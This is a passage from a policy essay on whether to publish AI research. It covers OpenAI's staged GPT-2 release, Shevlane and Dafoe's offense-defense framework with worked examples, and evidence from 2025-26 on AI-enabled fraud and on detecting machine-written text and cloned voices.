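OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe showed how heavily both its supporters and its critics relied on ideas from that field. Oxford may still have influenced the decision, because the 2018 report had already urged AI researchers to borrow from computer security. Its authors hoped that "responsibly disclosing developments that could be misused" would reduce the risk from less capable attackers. OpenAI could have got the idea from the report, from security researchers, or from both.

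Publicity probably affected when and how OpenAI spoke publicly. It wanted to be first, and it ended the section on its release strategy by telling readers that it was hiring. But it could have attracted a lot of attention by publishing the same impressive samples with the full model. The senior staff member also told Shevlane that OpenAI had expected the reaction to be "awful," so some people there seem to have expected to lose goodwill by withholding GPT-2, at least among researchers.

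Connor Leahy, the student in Munich who tried to copy GPT-2, at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. The terms of the release don't fit that explanation well. In its license for the smallest model, OpenAI let anyone modify the model and even sell copies, and asked only that users behave responsibly and label the text. In November it released the largest model too. A few months of exclusive use might have had some commercial value, but a company trying to protect a product would hardly have released it so soon.

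The most plausible alternative to Oxford's influence on the GPT-2 decision is the influence of OpenAI's own policy staff. The two overlap, because Brundage belonged to both groups. Clark and Amodei were already at OpenAI when they worked on the 2018 report, so it reflects OpenAI's thinking as well as Oxford's.

### Would OpenAI have done the same without Oxford?

OpenAI would probably have hesitated over GPT-2 anyway. Its leaders had expected since 2016 to publish less, and the model's fake news stories worried the people who tried it. It is less clear that OpenAI would have turned this hesitation into a public experiment, with stated reasons, selected research partners and published studies of the risks. Those features resemble proposals in the 2018 report, and three of its authors were at OpenAI and could argue for them. The Oxford work therefore probably influenced how OpenAI restricted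 GPT-2 more than whether it did so.

Internal messages from late 2018 and early 2019 could test this judgment, since they might show who first proposed withholding the model and whether anyone mentioned the Malicious Use report or Bostrom's paper at the time. Musk's lawsuit made public similar emails about OpenAI's views on openness in 2016. For GPT-2, the main evidence is still what staff told an Oxford researcher afterwards.

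## When does publishing research help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing research tends to help attackers more than defenders when it gives attackers knowledge that they can use and would not otherwise have had, and defenders can't turn that knowledge into an easy fix. Shevlane and Dafoe, building on earlier work about computer security and terrorism, broke this judgment down into factors that a researcher can consider one at a time.

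### Swire on secrecy in computer security

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, wanted to explain how two opposing views of secrecy could both be right. The traditional military view is that loose lips sink ships. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, because a system gets stronger when outsiders can inspect and attack it.

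Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around the pit next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, and less well when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It does little for a widely sold firewall (a program that blocks unwanted connections to a network), because hackers can try one attack after another and post whatever works online. The firewall's designers also learn from the attacks and can repair the flaws.

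Swire developed this into a model in a 2004 article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model considers separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

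Cryptographers assume that a good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) said his paper could be framed as asking how far that assumption applies outside cryptography. He answered that it often fails there, and Shevlane and Dafoe later raised much the same doubt about AI.

Swire ranked each effect as high or low and did not try to measure it. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that estimating what attackers learn from each attack was harder than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions. He also pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell how well attackers trade information with each other. Swire agreed that such estimates are often hard, and added that if attackers can manage with rough information, there is less reason to withhold the details.

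### Shapiro and Siegel on terrorism

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, both sides search for weak points, for example in an electricity network, and general information about the network speeds up both searches. While the terrorists keep looking, they may find a better target, but the government has more time to protect the targets it finds. If the government finds and fixes weak points much faster than the terrorists find them, releasing the information can reduce the expected damage.

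Shapiro and Siegel thought governments usually have this advantage, because outside researchers can join the search and terrorist groups have few analysts. But once a government knows about a weak point, releasing the information makes terrorists more likely to find the target, though it may also make an attack less likely to succeed. Release is more attractive if the terrorists probably know about the target already.

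Secrecy can also leave a target badly protected, because a private company bears only part of the cost of an attack and may spend too little on protection unless the public pressures it. American power companies, for example, kept few spares for large transformers that could take months to replace. The companies and the Department of Homeland Security got serious about stockpiling parts only after many published articles had drawn attention to the problem.

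Officials may withhold information to avoid blame. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials in American government and industry. When deciding whether to release information about a weakness, 91% gave at least a little weight to the chance that independent analysis would reduce it. But 53% thought a political backlash was "very likely" if they released such information and someone then targeted the weakness. Officials who expect blame have a reason to stay silent even when disclosure would make the public safer. AI researchers often have the opposite incentive, since publishing helps their careers.

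### What publication does for attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe combined these ideas into a longer list of factors and applied it to scientific research. For attackers, the factors include whether publication gives them anything new and whether they can use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe call the first factor counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers would have the knowledge even if the researcher had not published it. They might discover it independently or learn it from other attackers. For example, trucks and rail cars entering a chemical plant display hazard labels, so terrorists can get an idea of what the plant uses by watching the gate, and they would learn less from an official report on the same chemicals than it seems. By contrast, if airport detectors routinely missed one class of explosives, an attacker would probably need a lot of research to find out. Shapiro and Siegel, who gave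 both examples, would release the information in the first case and withhold it in the second.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable attackers. A government running a disinformation campaign might be able to build its own text generator, but many other attackers have less skill and computing power. Whether attackers would have gained the knowledge without publication also depends on what the researcher discloses. Few of the many groups that can rebuild a model after reading the paper could have come up with the ideas themselves.

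The second factor is how well attackers can absorb and apply the research. They have to come across it, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. A chemist in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, reportedly worked out how to make a nerve gas only after finding a missing formula in a chemistry magazine. The same magazine would probably have been useless to the Weather Underground, a small American militant group of the 1970s that Shapiro and Siegel used as an example of a group with negligible research capabilities.

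Attackers may also be able to use research meant for defense. The team that built the fake-news generator Grover used a detector to remove the articles it recognized as machine-written. The detector then had more trouble with the remaining articles, unless the team trained it on many of them. A propagandist with the same detector could filter articles this way before posting them. Shevlane and Dafoe gave this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

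### What publication does for defenders

Like attackers, defenders gain less from publication if they already have the knowledge. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and according to Shapiro and Siegel, officials in Seattle did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out. The warning was valuable because the officials didn't know which of their many buildings needed protection. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, a warning about it may be redundant.

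Defenders also need to be able to understand and use the research. A bank with its own engineers might use a paper on voice cloning to build a test for fake callers, but a small charity would probably have to wait for someone to sell it one.

Shevlane and Dafoe added three factors that apply only to defenders:

- **Resources for finding solutions.** Publication helps more if it gets additional people to work on the problem. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the example is a US border system that checked visitors' fingerprints. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade it by making their prints harder to read. They suggested taking more fingerprints from people with poor prints, and the program began to adopt a version of the idea.
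- **Whether an effective solution exists.** An aircraft can carry only so much extra weight, which limits how well engineers can protect it against a bomb on board. Publishing more about that danger is unlikely to produce a complete defense. For other attacks, being able to detect them may be enough.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. A solution is much harder to spread if millions of people have to replace equipment or change their habits.

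The more damage a flaw could do, the more the decision to publish it matters. A flaw in Facebook matters more than one in a small website, but this alone doesn't show whether publishing it would help or hurt.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication has the greatest effect on people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone."

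Simple arithmetic shows how the zone works. If an attacker has a chance c of getting a capability without the publication, and the publication has a chance a of equipping an attacker who would otherwise lack it, then publication raises the attacker's chance of having the capability by (1 − c)a. The table applies this formula to a text generator, using invented numbers. The formula does not come from Shevlane and Dafoe.

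| Attacker | c | Gain from the paper | Gain from paper and code | Gain from paper, code and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 0.02 | 0.98 × 0.01 = 1% | 0.98 × 0.05 = 5% | 0.98 × 0.70 = 69% |
| Criminal group with programmers | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 0.10 × 1.00 = 10% |

If only the paper is published, a criminal group gains the most and a hobbyist gains almost nothing. Publishing the code mainly helps the criminal group, whose programmers can use it. Publishing the weights makes a significant difference to the hobbyist, who no longer has to pay for training. A government gains little in any case.

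The zone can also extend to the most capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe imagined an "Einstein case," in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. If the government's c were 0.05 instead of 0.90, a paper it had a 90% chance of being able to use would raise its chance by about 86 percentage points. The "script kiddie" case, named after hackers who run other people's programs without understanding them, is at the other extreme, where almost anyone can exploit some software flaws with ready-made attack code.

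*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats how easily a model can be modified as a separate factor, because anyone with the weights can train the model further, either to detect malicious activity or to produce harmful content.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic can be extended to include defenders. This is again a simplification with invented numbers. Let m be the share of harm that defenses prompted by the publication prevent. If every attacker having the knowledge, with no new defenses, would cause one unit of harm, then expected harm without publication is c. With publication it is (c + (1 − c)a)(1 − m). Publication lowers harm when

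(c + (1 − c)a)(1 − m) < c.

Suppose a researcher finds a software flaw. Attackers have a 50% chance of finding it anyway, and publication would equip 80% of those who would otherwise lack it. If publication led to a patch that prevented 90% of the harm, the expected harm would be (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 without publication, so publishing would prevent most of the harm.

Now suppose the researcher has a new voice-cloning method, with c = 0.3, a = 0.5 and m = 0.2. Publishing it increases the harm from 0.3 to (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.52, a rise of almost three quarters.

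The difference comes mostly from m, the share of harm that defenses prevent. Publication lowers harm only if m is larger than the share of equipped attackers who owe their knowledge to the publication. That share is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, for the software flaw and 0.35/0.65, or about 54%, for voice cloning. These thresholds are fairly close, but a patch prevents 90% of the harm from the software flaw, while defenses against voice cloning prevent only 20%.

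Shevlane and Dafoe recommended comparing several ways of disclosing the same research. The voice-cloning researcher might have these options:

| Disclosure | a | m | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.30 |
| Publish everything | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Publish the paper but withhold the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Tell only banks and phone companies | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Telling only the defenders works best here, but that requires knowing who they are. Shapiro and Siegel thought selective sharing could work for a known weakness at a known site, because the government can contact the owner. For general information, they doubted that officials could identify the right experts or know what those experts needed. The managers of the fingerprint program had never considered that someone might cheat the system by degrading a print, so they had no reason to consult the people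 who found the problem.

The inequality treats all attackers as equally dangerous and leaves out timing, although criminals may use a method for months before a defense is ready. It also needs a separate calculation for each misuse, because a system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another, as Corsi and colleagues point out. If c is close to zero, publication almost always looks bad, because there was hardly any harm to prevent. The inequality is useful mainly for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on.

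### GPT-2, factor by factor

Some attackers, such as governments, could have trained a model like GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. Most spammers probably would not have made the effort in 2019, so releasing the weights would have given them a tool they lacked.

Attackers might not have been able to do much with GPT-2, since the people OpenAI saw discussing its misuse seemed to have little technical skill. A disinformation campaign also needs accounts and an audience, and the model was hard to steer toward a chosen message.

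That assessment could be too reassuring if it considers only one model. Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to judge a line of research by the models likely to follow from it. Grover and CTRL, for instance, soon made generated text easier to steer, and research on generating images can later help people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. However, following this advice makes the assessment more speculative, and almost any basic research could look dangerous if one looks far enough ahead at what it might lead to.

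The best-equipped defenders probably needed GPT-2's weights least. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that Facebook employed many AI researchers and invested heavily in preventing misuse of its site, so companies like it were the defenders most likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves. University groups had more to gain from a release because they had less money to train models. Both companies and universities could learn about the danger from OpenAI's announcement and its samples of GPT-2's writing, without the weights.

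The announcement also led more people to work on defenses, but only OpenAI's chosen partners had the larger models. Shapiro and Siegel's doubt about selective sharing applies here, because OpenAI could easily have missed people with useful skills.

Even OpenAI's best detector made too many mistakes to rely on alone, so no complete solution was available. A large website could at least install a detector for all its users, but changing readers' habits would be much harder. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that adjusting to less trustworthy information could be burdensome, and that people might start to distrust true information too.

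Overall, the factors support publishing the warning, the samples and most of the detection research early. They give less support to releasing the weights early, which would mainly have helped people who could not train the model themselves, both spammers and researchers with little money. OpenAI did roughly this. But the framework gives no way to decide how long to wait before releasing the weights.

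### If someone else would publish anyway

A researcher may argue that withholding a discovery is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this "counterfactual publication" and thought researchers should ignore it when deciding whether to publish. They cited *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, a post by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley for the Partnership on AI, which is committed to open research. The post discusses a dinner the Partnership and OpenAI hosted in March 2019 to consider whether AI researchers could review work before publishing it.

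Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose three labs have the same dangerous method, and each would withhold it if the others did. If each predicts that another will publish, all three may do so, and the prediction comes true because they acted on it.

This choice can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose other researchers' papers would raise the chance that attackers get the voice-cloning method from 0.3 to 0.9. Expected harm is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.76 with publication and 0.9 without it, so publishing seems to reduce harm. With these values of a and m, the result reverses when c exceeds two thirds.

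But this calculation overstates the benefit of publishing. If another group's paper would inform attackers, it would also prompt most of the same defenses. Publishing first therefore makes little difference, except that the harm and the defenses arrive sooner. The likelihood that someone else will publish is a much better reason for researchers to think their own decision matters little than to think that publishing makes people safer.

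The main reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that a researcher controls one paper and cannot set policy for a whole field. If others will publish anyway, withholding the paper prevents little harm, while other scientists lose a useful result and defenders may lose time. Shapiro and Siegel likewise treated what attackers probably know as a reason to release information, though they considered a government with its own secrets and did not discuss rival publishers. In their model, assuming that attackers know less than they do would lead to too much secrecy.

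The GPT-2 case gives some support to both sides. Several other developers held back models after OpenAI did, and Crootof's 2019 article in Lawfare called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" whose efforts had already influenced others. So other groups' decisions were not fixed in advance, but the Brown students still published their copy of the model.

A norm against publishing has to be very strong to work when many groups have the same knowledge. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A norm that halves each group's chance lowers this only to about 40%. To get it below 20%, each group's chance would have to fall to about 2%. With only two groups at 10% each, the chance that at least one publishes is 19%.

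The rule therefore seems most reasonable when a few groups have the knowledge and can still influence one another. It is weaker when many independent groups are close to the same result, and weakest when someone has already published. Shevlane and Dafoe also excluded the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. Excluding this argument is harder to defend, because no norm can make existing papers secret again. One possible defense is that small steps can add up to a dangerous capability even if each author is right that their own step was minor.

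### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested in an appendix that researchers could adapt it to accidents by thinking about careless users instead of attackers. The remedies would be different, because an accident often comes from a defect in the technology. If a text generator tends to produce racist or sexist text, its developers can delay publication until they have fixed the problem. Developers can't remove the danger of deliberate misuse in the same way if the harmful use depends on the same ability that makes the model useful.

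The framework also leaves out what Shevlane and Dafoe called structural risks, such as unemployment or military instability as a technology spreads. It excludes Bostrom's worry about a closer race for a similar reason, so a publication that passes the misuse test could still make a race more dangerous.

The framework also omits the general benefits of science. Publication contributes to economic growth and further research, and it lets the public see what scientists are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that these benefits might outweigh the harm even when publication makes misuse worse. They intended the framework to be one input to a decision about publication norms.

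They did not explicitly discuss global catastrophes. *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a forum post from 2020, guessed that they had avoided the subject to keep the paper respectable to a wider audience. A commenter worried that publishing such frameworks might lead people to tick boxes instead of thinking about a new threat. The post's author replied that this framework was too loose to use as a checklist, and that even a checklist could be an improvement if researchers would otherwise hardly think about the risks.

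## Is publishing AI research like disclosing a software flaw?

Publishing AI research resembles disclosing a software flaw only when defenders can turn what they learn into a quick, inexpensive fix. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary habits that a software update can't change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers not to assume that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports their warning. Defenders have become very good at recognizing undisguised machine-written text, but they do much worse with disguised text and with cloned voices on social media.

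### Arguments from computer security

In 2019, OpenAI and its critics both argued about GPT-2 in terms borrowed from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the field's ideas suited the critics better, because those ideas readily support publishing promptly and in full.

Rowan Zellers, who had released Grover to help defenders, argued that attackers could easily build their own model and that "security through obscurity" doesn't work.

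Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he wrote that they were dangerous but still favored openness, this time because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse, as in "information security research."

These arguments often work for software. Shevlane and Dafoe complained that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions without checking whether AI research has the features that make them true. Even the common advice to let users "decide for themselves" assumes that users have a good option.

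### Software, locks, viruses, drones and bombs

Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields, mainly by asking whether a good defense exists and how easily it spreads. The table is based on their examples.

| What someone publishes | Can defenders fix the problem? | What does it take to spread the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | An automatic update, or one change to a website |
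| A way to copy a building's master key | Only by giving up master keys | New locks in each building |
| A way to make a dangerous virus | Not always (HIV had no vaccine) | Vaccinating or treating many people |
| Better drone hardware | Not cheaply, because drones can reach many points by many routes | Protection at every site |
| How to enrich uranium | No | No adequate defense exists to spread |

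Publishing a software flaw also helps attackers relatively little. New flaws turn up constantly, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find the flaw themselves.

The lock example comes from Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher who showed in 2003 how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key to the whole building. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze had followed the custom of his own field, but locks, unlike software, can't be fixed with a download. The paper may still have helped some defenders, since a landlord who read it could decide that master keys were no longer worth the risk.

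Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. If researchers had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities, but neither could have used a centrifuge design to build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged that some basic facts, such as the size of the explosions, help people protect themselves. They also noted that nuclear weapons can deter an attack through the threat of retaliation, so knowledge that is useless for protection might still make war less likely.

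Secrecy in these fields roughly follows the same order. The Manhattan Project was more secretive than locksmiths and influenza researchers, who are often more secretive than people who look for software flaws. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that each field chose the right amount of secrecy, because governments and professional customs also affect what people publish.

### Why habits are hard to patch

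AI automates things that normally take human intelligence, such as speaking, writing and playing poker. It can therefore stand in for a person wherever people deal with each other at a distance, including by email, on the phone and in online banking. The criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice exploited people's habit of treating a voice as strong evidence of identity. This habit is a weakness, but it is also useful. A company that forbade its staff to act on any spoken instruction would lose time whenever the caller was genuine.

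Some researchers suggested simply warning society about generated text. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted this would be enough. They noted that even in computer security, people are often the weakest link, and it is hard to get them to use safe passwords.

Automated detection might mean that people don't have to change their habits. But attackers can train a system to evade a detector, and even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch a cloned voice, a phone company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept false alarms about ordinary conversations.

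In an analysis they called preliminary, Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively" concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good "in a significant fraction of cases," and more so than in computer security. They were more confident of the comparison, writing that "at the least," publication seemed to have less security value in AI than in computer security.

They supported this with examples and reasoning, but no measurements. Corsi and colleagues, also without measurements, later argued similarly that attackers have a natural advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than a comprehensive defense.

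### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has a section on AI for the first time. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the total, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts at almost $21 billion.

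| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

The fake executive scam is a type of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or business partner to obtain a payment. Victims linked only 1% of these losses to AI, which includes both AI-written emails and cloned voices. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

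Most of the money went to investment scams. Criminals used AI to generate thousands of conversations that looked different to each victim, and to make videos of celebrities recommending fake opportunities. These uses are closer to what OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

These figures probably understate how often criminals use AI, and the FBI notes that many victims may not recognize it. A few large crimes could also change the totals. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a single theft of $25 million through a faked video call. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it. The figures also don't separate criminals who used published models from those who used commercial services, so they can't show how much of the fraud resulted from openness.

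People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. This fits the argument about social habits, because protecting millions of individuals is much harder than changing one website's code.

However, some defenses don't require anyone to recognize a fake. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of that sum. In a separate operation, agents warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't known they were being cheated. Shevlane and Dafoe allowed for such institutional solutions, but their discussion of AI dealt mainly with detection and changes in behavior. The freezes cover only a small part of all fraud, but they work equally well whether the impostor is a human or a machine.

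### Machine-written text

Detectors of AI-generated text performed poorly for years. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), later tests found the accuracy of OpenAI's 2019 detector to be far below the 95% the company had reported. OpenAI released newer detectors and later withdrew them.

By late 2026 the best detectors were much better. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could tell if a person or a machine had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a specialized commercial detector, also identified 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the study's authors works for Pangram.

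On the imagined website, GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts. At its measured rates, Carbon would catch 9,700 of them and wrongly flag about 100 posts by people, while OpenAI's 2019 detector would wrongly flag 49,500.

Real posts would be harder to classify. The documents in the study averaged 751 words, and short comments give a detector less text to work with. Carbon flagged as AI-written 0.5% of the recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, although AI may have written some of the flagged articles. Carbon also detected AI prose in only 79% of the sampled texts that a person had planned and an AI had written or polished.

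Cost is another obstacle. Checking a million documents of this length would cost about $27,000 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376,000 with Pangram. A magazine could easily afford to check its submissions, but a large social network would have to check documents on this scale continually.

Attackers can also disguise the text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested detectors on AI text that other software had reworded to sound human. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the best caught 57% of the reworded texts, and four others caught between 5% and 20%. Desai and colleagues used different detectors, so the results don't conflict. Together they suggest detection works well against careless users but much less reliably against determined ones.

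A developer could instead watermark text as it is generated, adding a hidden pattern that a matching program can recognize. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* calls this potentially much more accurate than ordinary detection, but notes that OpenAI had not released a tool for it. OpenAI had said it was wary of stigmatizing people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. Watermarks also depend on the developer's cooperation, and a propagandist who runs a model independently can leave them out.

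Better detection has brought a new danger, because a tool that identifies machine-written text can also expose an anonymous reviewer or whistleblower. With much the same prompt, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers.

### Cloned voices

Commercial voice detectors can do very well on clean recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results of a test by the company Podonos, in which half the speech was real and half was artificial. The 18 commercial entries classified 71% to 99.9% of the clips correctly. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for Neural Defend, whose products came first, and vendors could see their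 results before deciding whether to publish them.

The difference between a good detector and an excellent one matters a great deal for phone calls. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of which use cloned voices. At the error rates in this test, Neural Defend's detector would catch nearly all the fakes and flag about 100 genuine callers. The detector from Pindrop, an established vendor, would catch 96 fakes but flag about 6,200 genuine callers.

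The test used English clips averaging about five seconds. Podonos has prepared phone-quality versions but has not published results for them. Neural Defend reports at least 99.69% accuracy for its own model on another test that includes telephone conditions.

Detectors of fake speech have done much worse on recordings from social media. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages. They compared 11 research detectors by equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to be as likely to flag real speech as to miss fake speech. Seven had rates below 2% on a standard test, but all 11 had rates of about 40% to 50% on the social media recordings, which is close to guessing. They did not test the best commercial products, so it is unclear how well those would have done.

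Deployment also raises the privacy problem that Shevlane and Dafoe expected. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) notes that many systems require users to upload their audio to someone else's computers. It instead proposes a smaller detector that runs in the user's browser, though larger models are generally more accurate.

Shevlane and Dafoe also worried that people would start to distrust true information. Müller and Choong found signs of this in an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recorded voices were real. Players recognized fake voices about as often as in a similar 2021 study (71.2% versus 72.9%), but they recognized real voices less often (64.1% versus 72.7%).

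This suggests that distrust is growing, but the comparison is imperfect. The players were volunteers, both the fake and the real recordings had changed since 2021, and people who play such a game expect to hear fakes. They might be less suspicious of an ordinary phone call.

### Propaganda

The evidence on propaganda is weaker than the evidence on fraud. Li and colleagues' collection shows that fake recordings of politicians and celebrities circulate on at least seven platforms. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 case in which the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a $6 million fine for a political consultant who used an AI-generated voice in automated calls. Neither example shows how many people believed the recordings or voted differently because of them.

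AI-written propaganda, OpenAI's best-known worry about GPT-2, is even harder to measure. People who lose money have a reason to file a complaint, but people persuaded by a fake article usually don't know there is anything to report. The fraud figures therefore can't show whether this fear came true.

### Attack papers and defense papers

If publication mainly helped defenders, one might expect researchers to publish many defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the attack and defense papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy.

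| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.1 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.1 |
| All sources, including preprints | 644 | 518 | 1.2 |

The imbalance is largest in computer security, the field from which AI researchers borrowed their arguments for disclosure. This may matter less for ordinary software, because the person who finds a flaw can leave the repair to the company that makes the program. No one can issue a similar repair when an attack exploits people's trust in voices.

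The count can't show that publishing AI research makes people less safe. It mostly covers attacks on AI systems, such as tricking an image classifier or extracting private training data, while Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with people who use AI to harm others. The labels can also mislead. Zhang classified tools for evading facial recognition as attacks, but a protester might use one for protection.

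The result also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of attacks on image classifiers and similar systems cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of provable defenses cited 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. If papers count once for each review that cites them, the ratio of attack to defense papers is 1.4 to 1. It falls to 1.1 without the review of attacks and rises to 1.9 without the review of provable defenses. Zhang acknowledged that the figures reflect how reviewers describe the field and don't measure its whole output.

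Zhang attributes the imbalance between attack and defense papers partly to defense being harder and partly to companies, which tend to keep their protections private. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one system under favorable conditions, but a defense has to hold up against many attackers without making the system much slower or less accurate.

### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of publication reply that people have to work on defenses for them to exist, and can't do so if they don't know about the danger. Zhang considered a version of this argument, in which researchers must map the threats before they can build good defenses. He found it reasonable for new areas but less convincing where researchers have already studied the attacks for years.

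Research on detecting cloned voices provides some support for openness. Selvarajan and colleagues blame the failure of free detectors mainly on old training data, which lacked examples of newer cloning systems. When Li and colleagues trained one detector design on different public collections of speech, its error rate on the social media recordings ranged from 28% to 49%, depending on the collection. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a similar gain. On one new commercial voice generator, a standard detector was right 40% of the time, compared with 87% for one with more varied training.

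Defenders therefore need plenty of fresh examples, and a published voice generator gives them an unlimited supply. But they can also get examples from a service whose developer keeps the model private, as the data-centric study did with nine commercial services. Similarly, the best general-purpose detectors in Desai and colleagues' study were models that defenders can use even though the weights are secret.

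Secrecy could also leave the public unprepared. In Müller and Choong's game, players learned after each clip whether they had been right. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, though some of the difference may come from weaker players quitting. Practice with real examples may therefore help people more than a general warning, which could just make them suspicious of everyone.

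The comparison with software is closest when researchers publish a new attack and defenders quickly adapt to it. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) examined a method that generates a voice from a picture of someone's face. Existing detectors could be retrained to recognize these voices from a modest number of examples, much as a company patches a reported flaw. But they then became worse at recognizing fakes made by methods they had not been trained on.

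## What publication and release practices followed GPT-2?

After GPT-2, AI conferences began asking researchers to discuss the harm their work might do, and leading companies began selling access to their best models instead of giving them away. The companies' decision to sell access had much more effect on who could use a powerful model. Governments have since begun to require the largest developers to disclose some information about safety, but still let them keep their code and weights secret.

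### Questions for researchers

Before Salesforce published its text generator CTRL in 2019, it sought advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with a wide range of member organizations. The Partnership's staff had drafted questions for researchers, and in one they asked researchers to imagine regretting publication a year later and to explain why. Salesforce described the process as "pre-release review from experts." According to Shevlane, however, Salesforce's researchers answered the questions privately and sent the Partnership only a summary of their conclusions. The Partnership's staff did not see it as their job to recommend for or against release.

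The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on two years of meetings and made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their paper adds, why they did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing power it took.
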